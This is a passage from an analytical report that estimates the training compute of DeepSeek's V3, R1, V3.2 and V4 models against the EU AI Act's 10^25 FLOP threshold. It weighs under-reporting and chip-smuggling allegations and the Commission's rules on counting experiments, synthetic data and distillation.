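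Ten per cent of V3's pretraining compute is about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Converting from cost in this way probably gives too high a figure, because R1's reinforcement learning achieved so few operations per GPU-hour. However, "more than 10 per cent" sets no upper limit, so the actual compute could be higher.

The table below adds up the whole family, including models that V3.2 was not built from. It assumes that post-training for V3-0324, R1-0528 and V3.1 each took 10 per cent as much compute as V3's pretraining. It also assumes that V3.1 started from V3-Base and that DeepSeek extended V3.1's context with as many tokens as it later used for V3.2. The range for that extension is wide because V3.1 still had ordinary attention, which takes a great deal of compute if all the passages are 128,000 tokens long.

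| Training | Basis | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | fuller count | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| R1 | reported hours at V3's pretraining speed | 0.2 × 10^24 |
| V3-0324 and R1-0528 | assumed, 10% each | 0.7 × 10^24 |
| V3.1, context extension | assumed, 944 billion tokens | 0.2 to 1.1 × 10^24 |
| V3.1, post-training | assumed, 10% | 0.3 × 10^24 |
| V3.2, extra pretraining | reported tokens | 0.2 to 0.3 × 10^24 |
| V3.2, post-training | reported as over 10% | 0.3 × 10^24 |
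| Total | | about 6 to 7 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek started V3.2 from V3.1-Terminus's base network, before post-training, so only V3's pretraining, the two later stretches of pretraining and V3.2's own post-training led directly to its weights. Together, these used between 4.7 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For V3.2 to have reached 10^25, its post-training would have needed more compute than V3's entire pretraining run, far more than DeepSeek's description of a budget "exceeding 10 per cent" of pretraining suggests.

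The 2025 models were all below the threshold, even with the compute of the whole family counted together. This would still be true if the assumed figures in the table were wrong by a factor of two.

### V4 and the 10^25 line

DeepSeek-V4 has two versions, both mixtures of experts, and the company pretrained them from scratch. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion with 13 billion active. The model card that DeepSeek (2026) published for V4 gives no figure for training compute, but the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the number of training tokens as 33 trillion for Pro and 32 trillion for Flash. The usual formula then gives:

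V4-Pro: 6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.70 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash: 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12) ≈ 2.50 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Flash is clearly below the threshold and took about a quarter less pretraining compute than V3. V4-Pro took nearly three times as much as V3 and is 3 per cent below the threshold. The rounding error in DeepSeek's figures could be almost as large as that gap. DeepSeek gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, and the unrounded values could put the compute anywhere from 9.5 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

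The rule of thumb omits work that the Commission's general formula would count, and counting that work raised V3's total by 22 per cent. V4-Pro keeps V3's arrangement for multi-token prediction, and its layers have the same width. If the extra module again uses about 10 billion FLOP per token, it adds 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP and brings V4-Pro to 10.03 × 10^24, just over the threshold. However, the 49 billion parameters probably include a lookup table of about 0.9 billion that converts each token into a list of numbers without any multiplication. Excluding the table subtracts 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total back under the threshold.

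Counting attention probably puts V4's pretraining above 10^25 FLOP. V4 compresses its record of earlier tokens, merging every 4 of them in some layers and every 128 in others, so its attention takes less compute than it would with V3's design. The published dimensions still imply up to 19 billion FLOP per token for the 4,000-token passages used at the start of training, or about 6 per cent of the rule-of-thumb figure. DeepSeek later lengthened the passages in stages to a million tokens, which takes more compute per token. Documents shorter than a full passage reduce the compute, because V4's tokens attend only within their own document. With all these corrections, pretraining alone comes to between 9.9 and 10.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

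Post-training adds to the total. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning and merged their abilities into one model by on-policy distillation. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that a specialist assigns to each possible next token, so every answer also needs a pass through the specialist. If post-training again cost about a tenth as much as pretraining, it would add at most 10^24 FLOP, and probably much less if the chips were used as inefficiently as they were for R1-Zero.

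V4-Pro therefore most likely exceeds 10^25 FLOP, with a total of about 1.0 to 1.2 × 10^25, though confidence in that should be modest. The whole range is within the 30 per cent error that the Commission allows, and so is the simple estimate of 9.70 × 10^24. A provider could therefore report V4-Pro, unlike V3 and R1, as either above or below 10^25 FLOP and stay within the tolerance.

Although V4-Pro crossed the training-compute threshold, DeepSeek itself placed it about three to six months behind the leading closed models of the time on standard reasoning tests.

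DeepSeek's next model suggests that the company may not need to keep using this much compute to maintain the same capability. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) gives the active parameters as 8 and 16 billion and describes the base model as performing fully on par with V4-Pro in the company's internal tests. Even with 16 billion parameters active for every token, a model trained from scratch would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP by the rule of thumb, more than three times the number used for V4-Pro.

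## Checking the claims that DeepSeek under-reported

V3 and R1 are below 10^25 FLOP only if the figures DeepSeek published are roughly true, and many people doubted them. Eleven days after R1's release, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis published *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which called V3's "$6M" training cost wrong and estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. American officials later accused the company of obtaining chips they had banned from sale to China. In much of the argument, people treated four different amounts as competing estimates of the same thing.

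| Amount | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of V3's final training run | about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | DeepSeek's parameter and token counts |
| Rental value of that run | $5.576 million | DeepSeek's GPU-hours at an assumed $2 each |
| Spending on V3's development | no published total | – |
| Cost of the company's servers | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis's estimate |

All four rows could be right at once. The AI Act's threshold is measured in compute, so it should be compared with the first row. Whether some of the compute used in development also counts is a legal question that doesn't depend on DeepSeek's honesty.

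### Where $5.576 million comes from

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million GPU-hours it reported by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million of the total, context extension for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek stated alongside the estimate that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

The result is what the run would have cost someone renting the chips at that price, not an audited bill or a company budget. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. If so, it probably paid no hourly rent. A different rental price would change the dollar figure but not the compute. At $4 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million and still take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

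The GPU-hours also seem to be partly a calculation. DeepSeek gave a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000, the total it reported for pretraining. DeepSeek appears to have multiplied a rounded rate by the token count instead of adding up the cluster's logs. The rounding hardly matters, because DeepSeek also gave the rate as 3.7 days per trillion tokens on 2,048 GPUs, which gives a total only 1 per cent higher. If so, the hours and the tokens are not independent measurements, and a false token count would make the hours false in the same proportion.

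Patel and colleagues object mainly to people reading the $5.576 million figure as the full cost of creating the model. They compare this to quoting one part from a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The figure excludes the several months of staff and GPU time spent developing multi-head latent attention, V3's method for compressing its record of earlier tokens. They attribute the figure to pretraining alone, which is slightly too narrow, but the other stages make up less than 5 per cent of it. They also write that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which is a fairer comparison than the $1.6 billion. On that basis V3 was several times cheaper, which is impressive but a much smaller gap than a comparison with a whole company's budget suggests.

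The figure covers V3's own post-training but not the further training that turned V3-Base into R1, so it is not the cost of R1 either. DeepSeek later estimated the cost of that further training at $294,000, using the same method.

The available figures on DeepSeek's wider spending mostly cover funding and hardware. CyberScoop, reporting on a US congressional investigation, puts High-Flyer's initial investment in DeepSeek at at least $420 million. That money was for the whole company, so it doesn't show how much V3 cost.

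### The estimated chip fleet

Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. They estimated that about 10,000 of these were H800s and another 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably mostly H20s, the version Nvidia could still sell to China at the time. They estimated that operating the clusters cost $944 million, on top of the $1.6 billion for servers. High-Flyer had also bought 10,000 older A100 chips in 2021, before the United States restricted exports.

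These are estimates by SemiAnalysis, an analyst firm. Patel and colleagues introduce them with "we believe" and "our analysis shows", and refer readers to the firm's model of the chip market for details. They also mention job advertisements in which DeepSeek boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs. That claim comes from the company itself, but a recruiter has reason to make the number sound large.

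Even if the counts are right, they don't show that V3's training run was larger than DeepSeek reported. The chips are spread across several locations and shared with High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving models to customers as well as for training. The 2,048 chips reported for V3 would be about 4 per cent of the total and a fifth of the H800s. Patel and colleagues themselves point out that all the large AI companies own many more GPUs than they use for any one training run.

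A large fleet shows that DeepSeek could have trained a larger model. At the rate implied by V3's reported GPU-hours, 20,000 H800s and H100s would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 17 days, if the company could link them into one cluster. But the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using could also have reached that total in about five and a half months, so evidence of more hardware adds little to the case that it could have crossed 10^25 FLOP.

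Three months later, the US House Select Committee on China repeated the estimate with a higher number and stronger wording. *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) claimed that the company's AI "was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips", which the company might have obtained by circumventing export controls. According to Claims Journal (2025), the lawmakers took the number from SemiAnalysis, so it is not independent support. The number is probably the sum of the 10,000 A100s and the 50,000 Hoppers. Access to 60,000 chips would also not show that DeepSeek used all of them to develop a model.

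### R1's missing compute figures

Patel and colleagues wrote that the absence of compute figures from DeepSeek's original R1 paper was "not an accident". They argued that reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data take a lot of compute, and that publishing the amount would have revealed that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it acknowledged.

The critics were right that DeepSeek left out R1's training figures, which it didn't publish until September 2025. But the figures, if accurate, don't fit the suspected motive of hiding chips, because publishing them in January would not have revealed any beyond those already disclosed. The two main stages of R1's further training ran on a quarter as many chips as DeepSeek had reported for V3, and creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 GPU-hours.

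The September figures also come from DeepSeek, so someone who thinks the company lied in January has no obvious reason to trust them. They are more credible because they are modest but not surprising. Even Epoch AI's January estimate, which was too high, required no more chips than the V3 cluster had.

### Allegations about restricted chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The H800 complied with the first version of the rules, so DeepSeek's account of V3's training involves no banned chips if the company bought its H800s while sales were still legal. The allegations against DeepSeek are about chips other than the H800.

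The House committee opened an inquiry into Nvidia's sales in Asia when it published its report in April 2025. It cited the arrest of three people in Singapore over alleged breaches of US export controls, according to FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. In June a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had substantial quantities of H100s acquired after the ban and had used shell companies to evade the controls (The Deep Dive, *DeepSeek Assisted Military, Evaded US Export Controls, Official Says*). Bloomingbit's *U.S. State Department*, another account of the interview, also reports a suspicion that DeepSeek used some of the chips remotely, in South-East Asian data centres. Nvidia replied that export controls had effectively taken it out of the Chinese market, which leaves open whether intermediaries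 had supplied DeepSeek.

A January 2026 letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) addresses V3's compute more directly. The committee had obtained internal documents from Nvidia, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek make large gains in training efficiency. As evidence, he quoted an Nvidia record: "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training".

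The quoted sentence appears word for word in the abstract of DeepSeek's own December 2024 report, and so does another phrase that Moolenaar quotes from the Nvidia records, about the co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware. Whoever wrote the Nvidia document was most likely copying DeepSeek, so the sentence is probably not independent confirmation from the company that made the chips. The letter is better evidence of what the committee believed. Moolenaar had strong political reasons to argue that DeepSeek needed far more compute than it admitted, but he accepted the 2.788 million hours and blamed Nvidia for making them sufficient. He also quotes Nvidia's explanation that it works with DeepSeek to support the AI ecosystem and improve its own products.

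In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a later, still unreleased model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. Nvidia is not allowed to ship Blackwells to China. The official said the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but would not explain how the US government knew. The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reported that Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. The Telegraph India's article of the same title reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said she was not aware of the circumstances.

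Technical evidence came in November with Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue examined weights that Chinese companies had released. A network starts training from random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of this pattern survive training, so DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations. For the six models he identified as trained on Blackwell chips, his strongest evidence ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

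Both versions of V4 matched Blackwell, while V3 matched Hopper. The V3 result agrees with DeepSeek's account, but the method can't tell an H800 from an H100, so it doesn't rule out the State Department official's claim. The method also identifies the chip that generated the starting values, which may not be the chip used for training. Barik points out in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* that the method doesn't establish that anyone brought the Blackwells into China. DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that Washington has since said it will require licences for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese clients.

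Even if the worst of these allegations are true and DeepSeek trained V3 on smuggled H100s, the chips' legal status has no effect on the number of operations. An H100 has the same peak speed as an H800 in the formats used for training, so DeepSeek could have reported H100s as H800s without changing its GPU-hours. It could also have reported a larger cluster as a smaller one that ran for longer, and the GPU-hours would again be the same. Export controls gave the company a motive to lie about which chips it had and how many, but much less reason to lie about how much text it trained on, which it would have had to understate to hide a run above 10^25 FLOP.

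### What hiding a larger run would have required

The table shows how wrong each reported figure for V3's pretraining would have to be. Tripling either the parameter count or the token count is enough, so the second column lists them as alternatives.

| DeepSeek's figure | Value at 10^25 FLOP | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 37 billion active parameters | about 113 billion | The number itself, from the released files |
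| 14.8 trillion tokens | about 45 trillion | Whether it is plausible |
| 2.664 million GPU-hours | about 8.1 million | Whether it fits the other two figures |
| H800 chips | no difference | That the starting values came from a Hopper chip |

To hide a training run above the compute threshold, DeepSeek would have had to misreport the GPU-hours and also either the token count or the active parameter count. If those two counts are correct, they fix the number of operations, and an extra 5.4 million GPU-hours would only mean that the chips ran at a third of the speed DeepSeek claimed.

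Active parameters are the hardest of these to fake, because outsiders can check them against the released files. In principle, DeepSeek could have trained the network with more experts per token and reduced the number before release, but there is no sign that it did. Reaching 113 billion active parameters would have required about 38 experts per token, and cutting that to the released model's eight would probably have made the network perform worse.

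The weights contain no record of the token count, so outsiders can only judge whether the reported number is reasonable. Epoch AI judged it in line with other models of V3's scale. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. DeepSeek reported 33 trillion for V4-Pro, sixteen months after V3, so 45 trillion would have been a lot of text in 2024, though perhaps not impossible if the company repeated some of it.

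The weights also contain no record of the GPU-hours used in training. Someone with a similar cluster could build a network with V3's published dimensions and time a few training steps to check whether 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens is achievable. This would test the reported training speed, but not how many tokens DeepSeek trained on.

DePue's estimate of the cluster's size is not an independent check, because it relies on DeepSeek's claim about the amount of training data. From that figure and the model's size, he estimates that V3 needed 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed, using the same arithmetic he applied to the newer models. He would have got a similar match for any token count, as long as DeepSeek had also reported a number of hours consistent with it.

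### Epoch AI's reasons for believing the figures

In January 2025, Epoch AI judged the accusation of under-reporting implausible. It argued that DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. By its calculation, the chips had reached only 23 per cent utilisation, or 17 per cent when calculated using the correct peak speed. DeepSeek could have claimed far fewer hours without contradicting the hardware's limits if it had wanted to invent an impressive number.

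Epoch AI also explained why the run was slow. For each token, the system has to send 7,168 16-bit numbers to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 10^20 bytes. If all of it had travelled over the cluster's slower network, at 50 gigabytes per second for each GPU, the transfers would have taken 11 days and 7 hours. That covers only the outward trip in the forward pass. With the return trip and the backward pass included, communication alone could easily have taken longer than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation and sent tokens to experts that were near each other in the network, but some loss of speed was still to be expected.

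This is good evidence that DeepSeek did not under-report its hours for the training it described. It is weaker evidence about the total amount of training, because Epoch AI's calculation depends on the ratio of tokens to hours. If DeepSeek had trained on 45 trillion tokens for 8.1 million hours and divided both by three in its report, Epoch AI would have calculated the same 23 per cent.

Its other argument concerns V3's performance, which had made many people suspicious. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as V3 and scored well below it. Epoch AI attributes the gap to algorithmic progress, since Llama lacks many of V3's design improvements. DeepSeek had been developing most of these during 2024, and multi-head latent attention, for example, was already in the DeepSeek-V2 paper. Patel and colleagues, though critical of the cost figure, also expected this kind of progress, citing an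 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls fourfold each year. So V3's scores can be explained without hidden compute, although this doesn't show there was none.

Under-reporting would therefore be hardest to detect if DeepSeek had trained the published design at the published speed, but for three times as long or on three times as many chips. Only the totals in its reports would then be false. A run three times as long would have taken 165 days on 2,048 chips, which fits between V2's release in May 2024 and V3's in December. Ruling it out would take the training logs, or testimony from someone who had seen them. But DeepSeek's accusers have produced no evidence of a longer run, and their evidence about the company's spending and chips would look the same if V3's reported totals were correct.

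## Deciding whether experiments, synthetic data and teacher models count

DeepSeek says its totals for V3 exclude "prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design and train the network again, usually at small scale, to see how much that part contributes. DeepSeek's breakdown of GPU-hours also has no entry for generating the answers that V3 learned from in post-training. V3's own training took about 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP by the fuller count, so the missing work would have to add another 6 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 to reach the 10^25 threshold. Experiments could plausibly have used that much, but generating the data almost certainly did not.

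### What the Commission counts

Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it covers only the compute that directly contributed to updating the parameters. To determine whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, a provider must calculate a larger, cumulative total. As a general rule, this total should include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some listed exceptions.

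| Compute | Treatment | Example from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's weights | Counts | V3's pretraining |
| Training of earlier weights that the model reuses or merges | Counts | V3-Base, in R1's total |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Answers written for R1's fine-tuning set |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | AI-written text on the web |
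| Experiments that helped only by teaching the researchers something | Need not count | Tests of R1's method on a 30-billion-parameter model |
| Training a teacher for distillation | Need not count | R1-Zero |
| Training a reward or value model | Need not count | The models that scored R1's helpfulness |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Need not count | Benchmark tests |
| Recomputation to save memory | Need not count | Values recalculated in V3's backward pass |

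The compute total excludes failed experiments but includes rejected samples. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed the full set to find those 10. If the developer had discarded the whole batch as a failed experiment, none of it would count. A developer that abandons a trial network can leave out the compute used to train it, but one that continues training the same weights has to include it.

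Some work, such as data filtering, appears on neither list. Developers often run a small model over web text to select the pages worth training on. The general rule suggests that this counts, because better data makes a better model. A filter with a billion parameters would use about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to read 100 trillion tokens, or 2 per cent of the threshold, so counting it makes little difference for now.

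The Commission's April consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), tried to separate experiments from training by date. It left out activities before the large pretraining run, such as prototyping, smaller test runs and tuning of the training settings. Under the final rules, the date no longer matters. An experiment halfway through post-training is exempt if it produces only knowledge, and data generated before pretraining counts if the model trains on it. This is an improvement because developers now generate much of their data with earlier models, before the next large run begins.

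The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Recital 111 counts compute used across activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". A court could read that as including ablations, since companies run them to make their next model better. But the Commission's reading seems more natural, because the recital refers to "the model" and an ablation trains a different network, which the company then discards.

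### Compute spent on experiments

DeepSeek has not published how much compute its experiments used, so the best available guide is other companies' spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of research compute spending that went into the final training runs of released models at three companies. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. The other two, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

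Denain and Wu took the two Chinese companies' total spending from these documents but had to estimate the cost of the final runs. They converted the FLOP for each released model into GPU-hours, using the 16-bit peak speed of an H800 for most models and an assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. They then multiplied the hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3. Because a company pays for research some months before it releases the result, they compared each period's spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

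| Company | Research compute spending | Period | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Training that model could have cost from $5 million to $51 million, and the middle estimate of $18 million is about 40 per cent of the company's training total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 6.4 to 23.5. That is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but could not remove the research behind it from total spending. Z.ai's share may be too high, since its disclosed spending covers only fees to outside suppliers, not hardware the company owns. Denain and Wu give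 two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix, and it is unclear which they used for the published shares.

The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but in all three cases most of the money went on something other than final runs. If the final run took the same share of spending at DeepSeek as at one of these companies, and the other work used the chips as efficiently as the final run did, dividing V3's 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP by that share gives its development compute, meaning all the compute used to develop the model. The last column assumes instead that the other work used the chips only half as efficiently.

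| If DeepSeek's share matched | Development compute, equal utilisation | Development compute, half utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (9.6%) | 3.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| Z.ai (12.3%) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| MiniMax (22.6%) | 1.5 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |

With equal utilisation, V3's development compute is above 10^25 FLOP in every row, and would be for any share below a third. DeepSeek probably had the hardware for this. At the speed of V3's pretraining, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have needed about a year and a half to perform 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but SemiAnalysis's estimate implies that DeepSeek had many times more chips.

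Still, this is an illustration, not an estimate of what DeepSeek did. Denain and Wu measured spending, and they warn that research gets fewer operations per dollar than a final run because of failed jobs, debugging and idle time between experiments. The last column shows that halving the utilisation brings the MiniMax case below the line.

The shares also describe whole companies, so dividing one model's compute by a share assigns that model a slice of all the company's research, in proportion to the size of its final run. DeepSeek's work on multi-head latent attention went into V2, V3, R1 and the models of 2025. Counting that work in full toward each model would count the same experiments many times, and nobody has written a rule for dividing it up. The spending outside final runs also doesn't closely match the Commission's exempt experiments, because it includes synthetic data generation,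 which the Commission counts.

DeepSeek's own share could be well outside this range. A company behind the leaders can learn what works from them, so it should need fewer experiments and put more of its compute into final runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this idea and Z.ai does not, but they draw no firm conclusion from three companies. It is unclear whether the idea applies to DeepSeek, which was following OpenAI on reasoning models while inventing much of its own architecture.

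Counting experiments would also raise the totals of V3's Western rivals. At the same shares, Llama 3.1 405B would go from 3.6 × 10^25 to between 1.6 and 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. If Meta and DeepSeek had the same share, Llama's total would still be eleven times V3's. The main effect would be to lower the threshold for everyone. At these shares and equal utilisation, a model would reach 10^25 FLOP with a final run of only 1.0 to 2.3 × 10^24. That would include V3, but so would simply lowering the number, and either change would also bring in many lesser models.

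A more basic reason to leave experiments out is that other companies can use the results. DeepSeek described multi-head latent attention in its V2 paper, and a competitor that adopts the method benefits from DeepSeek's experiments without repeating them. If experiments counted, the company that made a discovery would have a higher compute total than one that copied it, even if their models were identical. A threshold that is supposed to indicate capability should not treat identical models differently.

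### Synthetic data

The Commission's rule on synthetic data adds some compute to V3's total, because V3's post-training used reasoning examples written by an internal R1 model. DeepSeek has not said how many answers the model wrote or how many were rejected, but generating enough text to change V3's position would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At 4 FLOP per active parameter, a network of V3's size uses about 1.5 × 10^11 FLOP for each token of a long answer, so that much compute would produce about 40 trillion tokens, nearly three times the text in V3's pretraining.

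R1's fine-tuning set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. To generate 40 trillion tokens, DeepSeek would have had to produce more than 9,000 answers for each one in a set of that size. The 5,000 GPU-hours it reported for creating R1's data could have supplied at most 4 × 10^22 FLOP at the chips' peak speed. Any realistic amount of compute for generating V3's or R1's data is also far smaller than the 30 per cent error the Commission allows, which is about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for V3.

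For other systems, generating data can take most of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move by searching through possible continuations, and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. Counting only the learning step would miss more than 99 per cent of the compute. Generating data could also take a larger share of language models' compute as reinforcement learning takes up more of their training, so the rule may matter more for DeepSeek's later models than for V3.

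The experts suggested a different test, under which a developer would count an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games qualify because a stronger or weaker version of the program would have played different ones. Standard data sets do not, since other developers could train other models on them. Under this test, DeepSeek could probably leave out the examples that the internal R1 model wrote for V3, while the Commission would count them because they are private.

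The Commission's version is simpler, but it exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from the rest of the web. Read literally, the exemption would let a company reduce its compute total by publishing a data set it had generated itself. Record-keeping is also a problem, because a company may generate a large data set over several months, use parts of it in several models, and not know afterwards how much compute went into the part that a particular model used.

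### DeepSeek's own models as teachers

In distillation, the European Commission exempts the compute used to train the teacher model, even when the teacher is an earlier state of the same model. It counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs for the student if those outputs are private, because they fall under the synthetic-data rule.

V3's total therefore includes the compute used to generate examples with the internal R1 model but not the compute used to train that model, for which DeepSeek has published no figure. If DeepSeek built the model on V3-Base, nearly all of its training compute was V3's own pretraining, which is already in the total. If DeepSeek built it on V2, including the teacher would add V2's 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP plus the compute for reinforcement learning, bringing V3 to a little over 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Even mistakenly counting V3-Base twice would give only about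 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

R1's total includes all of V3-Base's compute because DeepSeek started from those weights. R1 was trained on text from R1-Zero and from the intermediate model that wrote most of its reasoning examples, but it didn't use either model's weights, so the training of both is exempt. The exemption covers R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours and an unknown part of the 41,000 used for the later rounds. Even if R1-Zero's training ran at V3's pretraining speed, excluding it would remove only about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 to 4 per cent of R1's total.

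This assumes that training R1 on cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero is distillation. The Commission does not define how distillation differs from ordinary synthetic data generation. If R1-Zero was only a data generator, the compute used to train it might count under the general rule, because that training clearly contributed to what R1 can do. R1 would be well below the compute threshold in either case.

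The distinction could decide whether V4-Pro reaches the 10^25 threshold, because its pretraining alone comes close. Training the specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it is exempt, though the compute used to run them when scoring the final model's answers probably counts. If pretraining was at the low end of the estimated range and most of the post-training compute went into the specialists, V4-Pro might stay below the threshold. If DeepSeek had instead combined the specialists by averaging their weights, all their training would have counted. Both methods serve the same purpose, and it is hard to see why a regulator should care which one a company chooses.

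### The distillation allegations

When R1 came out in January 2025, media reports suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained it on outputs from OpenAI's models. Doing so could have improved R1 while saving compute. DeepSeek responded in September, in exchanges with *Nature*'s referees for the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had learned from the web, including any AI-generated text already there.

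Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the paper's referees, said he could not be completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method showed it was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. That makes the denial more plausible, though DeepSeek could have used the examples even if it did not need them. The denial, as reported, also covers only reasoning examples, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs for writing or general conversation. Outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper.

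Anthropic made a similar accusation in 2026, mainly against MiniMax. According to Denain and Wu's summary, Anthropic alleged that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Because Anthropic published the accusation a year after R1's release, it is weak evidence about what went into V3 or R1, though it may bear on DeepSeek's later models.

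A model's behaviour sometimes suggests that it was distilled from another model. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because a model could learn to do this from AI-generated text on the web. The same problem would affect any attempt to prove distillation from a model's behaviour alone.

### Whether a rival's compute could count

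Even if DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models, as alleged, the compute OpenAI used to train them would not count toward R1, because the European Commission exempts the training of distillation teachers regardless of who trained them. Outputs that other people had already posted on the web would also be exempt, as public data.

Outputs that DeepSeek obtained privately are different. The European Commission's rule on private synthetic data covers the forward passes that produced it, and the Commission does not limit this to models the provider owns. Its April draft allowed reasonable estimates where a provider used someone else's model and could not know how much compute the outputs took. The Commission left this passage out of the final annex, but it lets providers choose their own method and asks them to document their assumptions, which has much the same effect. On the most natural reading,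 a small part of a rival's compute can count toward a student model's total.

Generating the rival model's outputs would have taken 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which would raise V3's total only from 4.0 × 10^24 to about 4.3 × 10^24. This estimate uses MiniMax's 13 million exchanges as an upper limit for DeepSeek and assumes that each ran to 10,000 tokens and that the rival's model had a trillion active parameters. Both assumptions are probably too high. Only the compute used to train the rival's model, which is exempt, could put V3 or R1 over the threshold.

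### Choosing between a narrow and a wide rule

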